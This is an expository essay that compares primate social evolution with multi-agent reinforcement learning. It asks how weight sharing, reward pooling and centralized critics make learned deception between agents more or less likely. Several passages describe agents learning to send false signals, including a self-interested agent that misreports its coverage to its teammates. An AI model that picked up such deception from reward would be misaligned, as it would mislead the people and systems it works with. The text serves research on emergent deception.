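# Disanalogies between multi-agent training and primate social evolution

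## The hypothesis, the artificial test, and what a difference between them can do

The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is the claim that the demands of competing and cooperating within social groups drove the evolution of primate intelligence, including the ability to deceive. Nobody can rerun primate evolution to test this, but multi-agent reinforcement learning seems to offer a substitute. In this method, several artificial agents act in one environment, and each learns to adjust its behaviour to raise its own reward. A researcher can design the environment so that the agents must both compete and cooperate, then see whether they begin to mislead one another.

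Such agents differ from primates in ways that bear on the answer. Often they all run on one set of network weights. They have no kin or offspring, their world restarts after each short run, a programmer defines their reward, and some of them start out as language models trained on human text. Some of these differences probably make deception more likely to emerge than it would be among monkeys and apes, and others less likely. The same experimental result can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on whether the setup favors deception or hinders it.

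### From Jolly to Byrne and Whiten

In the 1960s most researchers thought that technical problems, above all finding and handling food, had made primates clever. Alison Jolly, who studied lemurs in the field, noticed that they lacked monkeys' skill with objects but had similarly strong social skills, which suggested that the social skills came first. Nicholas Humphrey developed the idea in 1976, and Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten elaborated it in the 1980s. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (Dunbar and Shultz, 2017) attributes to them the view that primates live among rivals who are always trying to take their food and mates, and that a bigger brain helps an animal take these from others.

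Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021), in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, note that Byrne and Whiten's hypothesis was wider than its name suggests and also covered skill in managing coalitions. Later authors usually model and test the arms-race part of the hypothesis, in which each gain in cunning forces rivals to become more cunning still. This is the part that could explain runaway growth in intelligence.

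All versions of the hypothesis assume that the animals live for years alongside the same companions, know each of them individually, and depend on them. Lasting relationships give a manipulator something worth exploiting, such as an ally's help or a partner's tolerance, but they also make manipulation risky. Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, argue that life among individuals who recognize each other severely limits deception, because an animal that tricks the same companion with false alarms too often gets found out and may then lose the help it needs from others. They expected deception in such groups to be subtle and rare.

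### Tactical deception

Many animals deceive without any flexibility, as a moth does by looking like bark. Byrne and Whiten wanted a term that excluded such cases, so in 1985 they defined tactical deception as an act from an individual's normal repertoire, used rarely and outside its usual honest context, so that another familiar individual is likely to misread it, to the actor's advantage. In their example, a baboon chased by an aggressor suddenly stopped and scanned the horizon in the alert posture that baboons adopt when they spot a predator or a neighbouring group. Neither was there, but the pursuer stopped to look too and never resumed the chase.

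The definition depends on what an act does, regardless of what the actor has in mind. Researchers can therefore apply it to artificial agents by checking whether an agent's signal misleads a partner in a way that benefits the agent, without settling whether the agent has beliefs about the partner.

To get past scattered anecdotes, Whiten and Byrne sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists and assembled 75 candidate records. They sorted these by function into concealment, distraction, creating a false image of oneself, using a third party as a tool against the target, and deflecting the target on to a fall guy. A larger catalogue later allowed them to compare species while accounting for how much each had been studied. Byrne and Whiten (1992), in *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, found unusually high rates of deception in baboons and especially chimpanzees, but no evidence of it in strepsirrhines,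 the group that includes lemurs.

The best-known finding from this material is a correlation reported in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (Byrne and Corp, 2004). The volume of a species' neocortex, the outer layer that makes up most of a primate's brain, predicts how often observers report deception in that species, after a correction for observer effort. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor the size of the social group had a significant effect.

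The result is suggestive but does not prove the hypothesis. It fits a history in which the benefits of deception helped to enlarge the neocortex, but it fits equally well one in which the neocortex grew for some other reason and was then used for deception. The records are also mostly anecdotes, and the neocortex effect was not significant when *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) included a measure of each species' cooperativeness in the model.

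### The dispute over what made primate brains large

Dunbar and Shultz accept the correlation but reject the hypothesis as an explanation of primate brains, because it doesn't explain why the groups exist. An animal has little reason to stay with group-mates that mostly exploit it. Exploitation requires only a crowd, so hoofed animals that gather in loose herds on rich pastures should scheme and have large brains, but they do neither. Machiavellian behaviour also tends to break groups apart, so something else must hold primates together. Dunbar and Shultz propose that it is an external threat, chiefly predators. Animals respond to the threat by living in stable, bonded groups, and keeping such a group together requires a large brain. Scheming would then be a consequence of living in large groups, which offer many individuals to exploit.

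This objection is a problem for any artificial test. In a simulation, the programmer puts the agents together and they usually cannot leave, so the experiment assumes what Dunbar and Shultz say the hypothesis fails to explain. Such training runs can show what happens to agents that are forced to stay together, but not why they would stay if they could leave.

A second camp looks for the cause outside social life. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, used a larger sample of primates and newer family trees than earlier studies had. They found that fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters, and that several measures of sociality do not predict brain size once body size and ancestry are taken into account. Dunbar and Shultz (2023), in *Four errors and a fallacy*, reply that this is the wrong comparison. A species may need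 a better diet to support a large brain, whatever the brain is for, and in a regression a constraint can predict brain size better than the true cause does.

Work since 2024 has not settled the argument. The broadest support for the social side comes from *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 584 effect sizes from 103 studies in 17 animal orders. It found a positive link between sociality and cognition, whether the studies compared species, individuals of one species, or animals at different stages of development. The evidence for primates is more mixed. In *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions*, Bouret, Paradis and colleagues (2024) measured brains from 16 species, using the distance a species travels each day as an index of foraging demands and its population density as an index of social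 demands. Both were associated with a larger brain, but the link with travel distance was slightly stronger and more robust. When they dropped one species at a time, travel distance lost significance once and population density lost it four times. Population density is a weak proxy for social complexity, though, since animals living close together need not have complicated relationships.

Part of the disagreement comes from statistical method. In *What Relative Neocortex Size Tells Us About Social Evolution*, Dunbar argues that the link between neocortex and group size comes in steps, which the standard corrections for shared ancestry smooth out. An ordinary regression across his whole sample explains less than a tenth of the variation. A clear pattern appears once he sorts the species into four grades, with average group sizes of about 3, 9, 17 and 35. But he sorts them by how far each species'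 group size lies from the overall trend, so the differences in group size between grades are partly a result of the sorting.

Results outside the primates are mixed. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish and found larger brains in species from shallow and seafloor habitats, but no link between brain size and sociality. Large brains can evidently evolve without much social life, though this does not tell us how primates evolved theirs. Nearly all of this work is correlational, and brain size is a rough proxy for what an animal can do. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested ability directly by letting lemurs of six species steal food from one of two people, only one of whom could see it. Species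 that live in larger groups did better on this test, but not on a test of self-control. Brain size did not predict performance on either test. The sample is small, but testing ability directly is the right approach, and few studies have done it. The 2025 paper *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* calls the relation between social life and cognitive ability still unclear, which is a fair summary of the field.

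On the cultural account, a rival social explanation, large brains are useful because they let an animal learn from others, and reading minds serves learning before deception. Baimel and colleagues tested the two accounts against each other with 280 children aged three to seven. Each child watched an adult divide four stickers between two baskets, from which a second adult picked one. The child then played the divider against that same second adult. The children mostly copied the division they had seen, even when they lost stickers by doing so, and those who were better at reading minds were no better at exploiting their opponent. The result counts against the assumption that a good mind-reader will turn first to cheating, although young children in Vancouver are quite different from ancestral apes.

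An artificial experiment can provide evidence on one step of the hypothesis, that competition and cooperation among individuals who meet repeatedly are enough to make deception emerge. It cannot settle whether social life or diet enlarged the primate brain, because that step could be true even if the cause was a fruit diet.

### Multi-agent reinforcement learning

An agent in this field is a program that acts in a simulated environment. At each step it receives an observation, which is usually private and partial. For example, it may include what is in the agent's own field of view but not what other agents can see. The agent's policy, nearly always a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. The network assigns a probability to each available action, and the program samples one action from those probabilities. The environment then changes and returns a number called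 the reward. An episode is one bounded run of these steps, after which the environment is reset, usually along with the agents' memories. Training consists of a great many episodes, with small changes to the network's weights along the way.

In the simplest family of methods, known as policy gradients, the change for agent $i$ after an episode is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha \sum_t G_{i,t}\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})$$

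Here $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of the agent's network and $\alpha$ for a small step size. The term $\pi_{\theta_i}(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})$ is the probability that the policy gave to $a_{i,t}$, the action the agent took at step $t$, given its observation $o_{i,t}$. The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. $G_{i,t}$ is the total reward the agent collected from step $t$ to the end of the episode, and it sets how far the weights move. Practical versions subtract an estimate of the expected reward from $G_{i,t}$, so that an action becomes more likely when the reward was higher than expected and less likely when it was lower.

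The formula has no term for honesty. Suppose there are two agents and two bushes, one of which has fruit. The first agent sees which one and can signal "left" or "right"; the second sees only the signal. If both agents are rewarded when either finds the fruit, truthful signals bring more reward, and the update strengthens them. If only one of them can eat, a false signal sends the rival to the empty bush and leaves the fruit for the sender, so the same update strengthens lying. But the receiver's weights are changing too. Once false signals are common, following them no longer brings reward, so the receiver's policy drifts towards ignoring them and the sender needs a better strategy.

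This back-and-forth links the method to the hypothesis. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, start from a thought experiment about the board game Go. A lone player who has to surround as much territory as possible with black stones soon learns to line the edge of the board, and then has nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white stones, the game can occupy people for millennia. They call the process an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that the learners generate for one another because each one's progress changes the problem the others face. The rivals take the place of the teacher who would normally arrange a curriculum, and at each stage they are roughly as good as the learner.

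Leibo and colleagues list Humphrey's theory as an example of an autocurriculum in nature. In this theory, an animal needs to manipulate its companions to climb the dominance hierarchy. As its companions get cleverer, it must too, until anatomy stops the brain from growing. They add that such sequences can stall. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the players may cycle through the same three strategies forever.

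Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, describe the connection more specifically, as Machiavellian selection. Long relationships make reciprocity possible, reciprocity makes cheating worthwhile, cheating makes it worthwhile to detect cheats, and detection makes it worthwhile to evade detection. They distinguish this from a simpler kind of group life in which interactions are anonymous and depend only on who is nearby. This matters for experiments because putting many agents in one environment is enough to produce the anonymous kind, while the other kind requires agents that can tell one another apart and have some reason to care who is who.

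### Incentive effects and learning effects

A difference between training and primate life can change the outcome in two ways. An incentive effect changes whether deception benefits the deceiver, and a learning effect changes how easily a learner finds a deception that would benefit it. Leibo and colleagues make a related distinction between choosing a strategy and learning to carry it out through a sequence of elementary actions.

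In the update above, an action has to occur before reward can strengthen it. Suppose two deceptions would earn the same reward (the numbers here are invented). One is a single false signal, which an untrained policy emits half the time. The other needs six particular moves in a row, each picked with probability 0.1, so the full sequence occurs about once in a million attempts. The policy will discover the false signal at once but may never discover the sequence. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe this as the general difficulty of large environments, where a complex behaviour may take so long to occur by chance that the learner has no gradient to follow. An arms race helps by supplying intermediate steps. A clumsy trick works on a naive victim, and the trick can then improve as the victim does.

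There are at least two possible explanations when a researcher sees no deception after long training. Deception may not increase the agents' reward, in which case more training will not produce it. Or it may increase reward but be hard to discover, in which case more training might produce it, as might better exploration or opponents whose difficulty increases more gradually.

The deceptions also differ in kind, and the primate records are more helpful on this than the definition. A crude lie is a false signal that works on whoever receives it, such as the false alarm calls of wild tufted capuchin monkeys. Theory predicts that receivers will come to ignore a signal that is wrong too often, but *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* explains that a high rate of false signals can last when ignoring a true one is dangerous and responding to a false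 one does little harm. A monkey that ignores a true alarm may die, while one that responds to a false alarm loses a little food. Under these conditions, a liar needs to know almost nothing about its victim.

Concealment fitted to a particular victim is more demanding. Whiten and Byrne print a record from the primatologist Hans Kummer, who was watching hamadryas baboons from a cliff. A female spent twenty minutes gradually shifting about two metres, still seated, until she was behind a rock about 50 centimetres high. There she began to groom a young male, which the group's leader often would not tolerate. The leader could see her tail, her back and the top of her head from where he lay, but not her arms or the young male, who sat bent over. Her position depended on what the leader could see, so a simple rule such as "move until you cannot see the leader" would not have put her there.

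Whiten and Byrne contrast her with a chimpanzee called Dandy, who dropped his hands over his erection when an older male came round the corner. That could have been a fixed habit of covering up when a rival appears. By their criterion, a deceiver is tracking the victim's attention if it adjusts only to what the victim can attend to as the victim's head, eyes and body all change position. Field observers rarely get the chance to vary these details, but an experimenter working with artificial agents can easily move the victim, block its view or swap it for another, and check whether the concealment changes to match. In MacLean and colleagues' experiment, the lemurs passed part of such a test. They preferred the food of a person whose back was turned, but performed at chance when the only clue was whether a headband covered the person's eyes or mouth.

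The hypothesis is about intelligence, so concealment fitted to what a particular victim can see is better evidence for it than crude lying. Crude lying in a simulation shows only that the game rewards false signals. A difference between training and primate life can also make one kind of deception more likely and the other less likely. For example, it can make blunt lies useless while making it easier to learn what a particular victim can see.

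### Reading a result from a setup that leans

Let H be the claim that competition and cooperation within lasting groups are enough to produce deception under primate conditions. A feature of the training setup is inflating if it makes deception more likely to emerge than it would be under primate conditions, and suppressing if it makes deception less likely. By Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds on H by the probability of that result if H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. The table works through an example that starts with even odds on H and uses invented numbers throughout.

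| Setup | Chance of deception if H is true | Chance of deception if H is false | Belief in H if deception emerges | Belief in H if none emerges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to primate conditions | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Inflates deception | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Suppresses deception | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.46 |

Deception was likely in the inflating setup whether or not H was true, so observing it raises belief in H only from 0.50 to 0.58. A researcher who mistook that setup for a faithful one would report 0.89. The null result in the suppressing setup is even weaker evidence, because hardly any runs would have produced deception either way, and belief falls only from 0.50 to 0.46. Outcomes that go against a setup's bias are more informative. Honesty in the inflating setup is good evidence against H, and deception in the suppressing setup is nearly as strong evidence for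 H as deception in a faithful one.

More runs do not fix this problem. After a hundred runs of a setup that inflates deception, you can estimate very precisely how often that setup produces it, but you are about as unsure as before how often deception would have occurred under primate conditions.

How misleading an inflating feature is also depends on how it works. H can be false because deception would not benefit primates, or because it would benefit them but they would never discover it. A feature that only makes deception easier to discover produces false positives in the second case but is harmless in the first, where there is no benefit to find. A feature that makes deception beneficial when it otherwise would not be misleads in the first case but not in the second, where it adds a reward without making deception easier to discover. To judge a difference, one therefore needs to know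 its mechanism as well as its direction.

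## Parameter sharing: when deceiver and victim run on the same weights

Training many agents at once takes the fewest computing resources when they all use the same network. Researchers call this parameter sharing, and in many papers they mention it only as an implementation detail. Primate groups have no equivalent. Even closely related baboons have separate brains, so when one learns a trick, the other does not immediately know it too. In a simulation with shared weights, the agent that lies and the agent that believes the lie can be the same network receiving different observations.

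### Four ways to give agents their networks

Under full sharing, every agent's policy uses the same weights. The agents still often act differently, because each feeds its own observation into the network and the program samples each action separately. But two agents with the same observation have the same probability of taking each action. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) treats this sameness as a possible drawback when a task needs complex coordination.

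The usual remedy is to attach a label to each agent's observation, for example a row of zeros with a single 1 in that agent's place, so that the network can respond differently to each agent. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such labels so that agents on one network can take on different roles. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a single labelled policy can be optimal for every agent. With labels, no two agents ever give the network the same input, so one function can represent a different best policy for each label.

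The proof covers what one policy can represent, but not whether training can learn it. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) compared their own method, selective sharing, with full sharing, sharing with labels and fully separate networks. Selective sharing first trains a model to predict each agent's next observation and reward, with the agent's label as an input. It then groups agents with similar encodings into clusters and gives each cluster its own network.

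The table gives the summed returns of all agents on two of their tasks, where higher is better. In the colour task, each of 30 agents must move to the one of five landmarks that matches its own colour, but agents cannot see their own colours. In the warehouse task, 16 robots of two colours earn a reward only when they deliver a requested shelf of the right colour.

| Arrangement | Colour task | Warehouse task |
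|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | −1438 | 1.0 |
| Sharing with labels | −547 | 21.3 |
| Selective sharing | −372 | 32.3 |
| Separate networks | −401 | 0.3 |

Full sharing cannot solve the colour task, because nothing indicates which landmark is an agent's own. Adding labels supplies that information, but the labelled agents still did worse than agents with separate networks. In a related test, a wider network did not help. Christianos and colleagues conclude that the agents interfere with one another, because an update that helps one overwrites what another needs. In the warehouse, however, where rewards are rare, separate networks learned almost nothing.

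When two opponents in a competitive game share one labelled network, the network plays both sides, the label identifies which side it is playing, and every update changes both players. Terry and colleagues therefore call this arrangement equivalent to naive self-play, where self-play means training an agent against copies of itself. This form is naive because the opponent is always the current version of the network, whereas in the self-play that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the opponent is a previous version.

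### Same weights, separate interests

Agents with shared weights may still have reason to deceive each other, even if they are like clones and the network loses as victim whatever it gains as deceiver. If sharing weights removed every reason to deceive, experiments with shared weights could never produce deception, and their null results would provide no evidence about primates.

The donation game shows what is wrong with the argument. Each of two agents decides whether to give. Giving costs the giver $c$ and brings the other agent a larger benefit $b$. If agent $i$ gives with probability $p_i$ and its partner $j$ with probability $p_j$, agent $i$ can expect a return of

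$$J_i = b\,p_j - c\,p_i$$

Under full sharing both probabilities are the same number $p$, so each agent's expected payoff is $(b - c)p$. With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, both earn 2 if the network always gives and 0 if it never does, so an agent that knew the other ran on the same weights would give.

The standard update does not take this into account. It credits each agent's action with that agent's own return. Agent 1's choice affects $J_1$ only through the cost, because the benefit depends on what agent 2 does. Agent 1 therefore contributes $-c$ to the update and agent 2 contributes the same. Both contributions go to the same weights, so the update is proportional to

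$$\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial p_1} + \frac{\partial J_2}{\partial p_2} = -2c = -2$$

The network learns to stop giving, and both agents end up with nothing. Suppose the update instead credits the total return to both agents' actions. Each gift adds $b - c$ to the total, and the update is proportional to

$$\frac{\partial (J_1 + J_2)}{\partial p_1} + \frac{\partial (J_1 + J_2)}{\partial p_2} = 2(b - c) = 4$$

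The network learns to give when training pools the agents' returns, but not when each agent is credited only with its own. The agents share weights and play the same game in both cases, so sharing weights does not align their interests unless training also pools their returns. The same is true of many copies of one language model. Robots that evolve with identical genomes are different because selection can act on what all copies of a genome achieve.

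Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) prove a general version of the pooled result in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. If an update on shared weights credits every agent's return to every agent's actions, then under standard conditions it converges to a local maximum of the summed returns.

The same reasoning applies to lying. Take again the two agents and two bushes, only one of which has fruit, and let only one agent eat. The sender lies with probability $q$. The receiver follows the signal with probability $f$ and otherwise goes to the other bush, so it finds the fruit with probability

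$$f(1 - q) + (1 - f)q$$

The sender eats in all other cases. When the update credits each agent with its own return, lying increases as long as $f$ is above one half, and following increases as long as $q$ is below one half. A single network with a label for each seat is under the same two pressures as two separate networks. If training pools the returns, both pressures vanish, because one of the agents always eats and the total is 1 whatever the signal. In a purely competitive game, pooling therefore removes the incentive to be honest as well as the incentive to lie.

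Experiments partly bear out the derivation's prediction that returns depend much more on pooling rewards than on sharing weights. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents in nine games that set individual interests against those of the group. When all agents used one network, a common reward typically led to higher returns than individual rewards. In a game called Coins, an agent earns 1 for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2. In runs that varied the degree of reward pooling, the mean return in Coins was 39 with individual rewards and 164 with a common reward. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river, it rose from 0 with individual rewards to 970 with a common reward. When Guo and colleagues compared shared with separate networks, the learning curves were essentially identical.

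The results of Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, fit less well. They placed 900 agents on a grid, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. The game is equivalent to a donation game in which giving lowers the giver's payoff by $c$ and raises the neighbour's by $1 + c$, with $c$ between 0.1 and 0.4. Each agent learned from its own payoff, so by the $-2c$ result, giving should die out. But when all 900 shared one network, agents gave more than 55% of the time if $c$ was low and there was little random exploration. Weng and Lee also split the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. They present this as a partial remedy, because giving then fell less under heavy exploration. But the grouped agents gave so much less overall that Weng and Lee had to set their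 threshold for a collapse of cooperation at 15% instead of 55%.

A plausible explanation is that the derivation assumes a single meeting without memory. On the grid, agents observe their neighbours' last moves, and the update counts later rewards, so a gift can be worthwhile if the neighbours respond to it. When all agents run on one network, they all adopt a rule such as "give if your neighbours gave" at once. With ten networks, most of an agent's neighbours run on other networks and may not follow the same rule. If this is right, sharing parameters can make exploitation less rewarding in repeated games even when returns stay separate. That would be a suppressing incentive effect, since primates also meet repeatedly but each has to learn reciprocity for itself. The evidence is indirect, though, because agents on the grid can withhold a gift but have no signals to falsify.

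### What one network learns in both seats

Sharing weights also changes how easily the agents learn to deceive and to detect deception. The weights determine how the sender's signal depends on what the sender knows, and the receiver needs to know that relationship to interpret the signal. If the network lies 80% of the time as sender, its best policy as receiver is to go to the bush the signal didn't indicate, and the weights it uses to make that choice already determine the 80% rate.

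This does not guarantee that the receiver uses the information. With labels, the network may handle the two roles in largely separate parts, and Terry and colleagues' proof does not require the roles to have anything in common. But if the roles overlap inside the network, practice at deceiving should make deception easier to detect. That would suppress crude lies in particular, because they depend on victims that have not yet learned to detect them.

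Primate groups always contain easy victims, because young animals are naive and adults differ in experience and skill. A shared network leaves no naive individuals, because each update reaches every agent. Successful lies should therefore be short-lived, even if training keeps producing new ones.

Equal opponents can also speed up the development of deception. In self-play the opponent always has the same amount of training as the learner, so small improvements are likely to bring reward. The resulting autocurriculum can also cycle, as it does in the bush game when lying and following reverse each other's gains.

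Pooling experience also has a simpler effect, which is to reduce the number of attempts each agent needs to benefit from a rare discovery. If a hundred agents have separate networks, each needs about a million attempts to find the invented six-move trick, which occurs about once in a million random attempts. If they share one network, one of them finds it after about ten thousand attempts per agent, and the resulting update makes the trick more likely for all of them. The warehouse results show how much this can matter when success is rare. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) similarly reports that sharing, averaged over nine algorithms, raised returns in every environment except simple matrix games, and the gains tended to be larger where rewards were sparser. The averaged differences do not look statistically significant, but some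 of the differences on particular tasks do.

Pooled experience should thus make profitable but hard-to-find deceptions more common. It also helps victims find rare countermeasures faster. Interference between roles has the opposite effect, because a deceiver and its victim have quite different tasks. In the colour task, a single labelled network had trouble learning several roles at once, even without competition. The net effect probably depends on how rare the reward is and how different the two roles are.

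A signal can mislead only once it has a meaning. Among agents with separate networks, a convention has to spread from one to the next, but when all agents send and receive on the same network, a change in how they use a signal reaches all of them at once. Guo and colleagues describe separate networks as a way to keep agents from converging on uniform conventions. Speaker-Listener, in which one agent has to tell another where to go, was one of the tasks in the cooperative benchmark that clearly gained from sharing. Sharing therefore also speeds up deception, because agents can lie sooner when conventions form faster.

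However, a convention may never form if the agents have no common interest. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reviews a negotiation experiment in which agents could exchange proposals and free messages. When each agent learned only from its own reward, they coordinated through the proposals alone, and later work on social dilemmas had similarly negative results. If agents in such a setup never lie, it may be because they never learned to use the messages to communicate.

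Finally, parameter sharing reduces the differences between individuals. Deception can persist in a stable group if it is rare enough that others keep believing the signal, and it can be rare because few individuals lie. Full sharing rules out such a dishonest minority because every agent lies at the same rate in the same situation. The network can imitate one by lying in, say, 5% of cases, which is the same as one habitual liar in twenty to a receiver that can't tell the senders apart. A receiver that can recognize individuals gains nothing from doing so, because all of them are equally likely to lie. This removes part of the social problem that the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis relies on, namely working out whom to trust and whom to fool.

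Labels allow agents to differ again but do not ensure that they will. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, added labels for this reason when they trained football teams against a built-in opponent. Teams with separate networks won slightly more often than teams that shared one in some scenarios, but less often in counterattacks, and they took much longer to train. The extra training time explains why researchers often avoid separate networks, the arrangement closest to primate life.

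Shared weights also make a successful deception harder to interpret. Suppose a deceiver fools its victim by hiding behind a rock. It may have learned to track what others can see, or it may only have learned what fools the network they both run on. The experimenter can distinguish these by pairing the deceiver with a victim that was trained separately.

Self-play agents can do badly against opponents they did not train with. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) reports tests in Simple Push, a game between an aggressor and a defender. A new opponent, trained to beat the self-play agents, failed to outperform them. The researchers then added a channel that showed each agent a token chosen by the other. The tokens had no effect on the game or the rewards, yet the new opponent succeeded when there were 50 or more to choose from. Self-play had prepared the victims only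 for the behaviour that self-play produces. The victims may have been confused rather than tactically deceived, since tactical deception needs a signal that the victim normally takes to mean something.

### Whose return shapes the message

The experiments closest to the question are about learned communication, where the form of the message affects how the sender learns. A message can be an ordinary action, such as "left" or "right", which becomes more likely when reward follows. It can also be a list of numbers that feeds directly into the listener's network, in which case the training program can calculate how a small change to those numbers would change the listener's output and adjust the sender's weights accordingly.

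*Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pina, Artaud and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens to messages of this second form when agents stop sharing weights. Each agent had one network for acting and another for producing messages. An agent's prediction error depended on the messages it received, but not on those it sent. With separate networks, therefore, no error reached the sender's message network, and its weights never changed. Shared networks avoid this problem because the same network produces the messages an agent sends and those it receives. Pina and colleagues fixed the problem for separate networks by having each agent read its own message as well.

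They tried both versions on two cooperative tasks. In one, four predators had to catch two prey on a seven-by-seven grid, with a penalty whenever a predator attempted a capture alone. The predators failed without messages and earned positive returns with messages, whether or not they shared networks. In the other task, a StarCraft battle of three units against five, messages made little difference, but agents with shared networks learned much faster.

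All of these agents worked for a team reward, so they had no reason to lie. But the equations show that if rivals shared networks, the listener's error would still adjust the sender's messages to make them more useful to the listener. Primates face no such pressure, because the brain of an animal fooled by a false alarm call does not correct the call. In the repaired version with separate networks, the sender's own error shapes its messages, which pushes it neither to inform others nor to mislead them. In either setup, researchers could easily mistake honesty produced by the training method for a fact about social life.

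Blumenkamp and Prorok applied the opposite training pressure, and their agents learned to lie. They first trained a cooperative team on shared weights with pooled returns. Then they replaced one member with an agent that had its own weights and learned only from its own reward, while the rest of the team stayed fixed. Training adjusted this agent's messages according to how they affected its return by changing the other agents' actions. The three tasks were covering a whole map, covering one half of a divided map, and reaching assigned goals without blocking one another. The table gives the self-interested agent's average return.

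| Task | Without messages | With messages | With messages, after the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the map | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Covering half the map | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Reaching goals | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

To check what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder on the messages of cooperative agents. It showed that the team members reported truthfully which areas they had covered, while the self-interested agent sent false reports. On the map task, the team's average return fell from 67.1 to 45.6. After the team retrained with the liar present, its return recovered to 60.8, and the liar did worse than it had without any messages. In an environment where the agents did not compete for resources, messages gave the self-interested agent no advantage.

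This is good evidence that a separate interest in a contested resource can produce lying, but not that separate weights are needed. The experiment gave one agent its own weights and reward, and kept its victims from learning. By the reasoning in the donation game, the agent lied because of its separate reward, and the lies kept working because the victims were fixed. The lying agent also had an advantage that no primate has, since its update used the inner workings of its victims' networks. The two sides never learned at the same time, whereas on shared weights they would. The team's recovery suggests that lies would not last long under shared weights either, but this is a guess.

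None of these comparisons between shared and separate networks measures deception, including the 2025 and 2026 ones in mixed-motive games. A direct test would run all four combinations of shared or separate weights and individual or pooled returns. The game would have contested food and signals that agents can fake, and both sides would keep learning throughout. Messages should be ordinary actions, so that a victim's error can't pass back through the message and correct the liar. Researchers would count how often false signals mislead a receiver to the sender's benefit, then repeat the count with receivers from a different training run.

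## Centralized critics: training with access to what the victim sees

Many training methods give each agent two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. The critic learns to predict how much reward will follow, and its predictions replace or correct the raw return $G_{i,t}$ in the update. The raw return depends on luck and on what the other agents did, so learning from it alone is slow and erratic.

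Only the actor is needed once training ends, so the critic can use information that the actor never receives. This arrangement is called centralized training with decentralized execution. A centralized critic takes in the observations and actions of all agents, including rivals, while each actor uses only its own observations. Primates have no equivalent. A baboon can see where a rival sits and which way it faces, but its brain doesn't receive the rival's view of the scene.

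### What enters the critic

The best-known method of this kind is MADDPG, short for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, which Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. In its general form, the gradient for agent $i$ is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid o_i)\; Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)\right]$$

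The first factor contains only agent $i$'s own observation $o_i$ and action $a_i$. The second is the critic's prediction of agent $i$'s return, which depends on the actions of all $N$ agents and on $\mathbf{x}$. In the simplest case, $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of all agents' observations. Each agent has its own critic, so the method also works for agents with opposed rewards.

MADDPG itself uses a policy $\mu_i$ that outputs a definite action instead of probabilities, and its gradient is

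$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J(\mu_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x},a \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i} \mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the program draws samples. The last factor measures how agent $i$'s predicted return would change if its action changed slightly while all the others acted as recorded. If agent $i$ is a deceiver, training can therefore calculate which adjustment would have raised its predicted return, given what the victim observed and did at that moment. The critic's training also uses every agent's policy to calculate what that agent would do next.

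### Hiding a target by covering every landmark

Lowe and colleagues tested the method on a task they call physical deception. In the smallest version, two cooperating agents and one adversary move around a plane with two landmarks, one of which is the target. The adversary observes the positions of the agents and landmarks, but only the cooperating agents observe which landmark is the target.

The team's reward rises as its nearest member gets closer to the target, so only one member needs to reach it. The designers chose to reduce the team's reward as the adversary gets closer to the target. The adversary's reward depends only on its own distance from the target.

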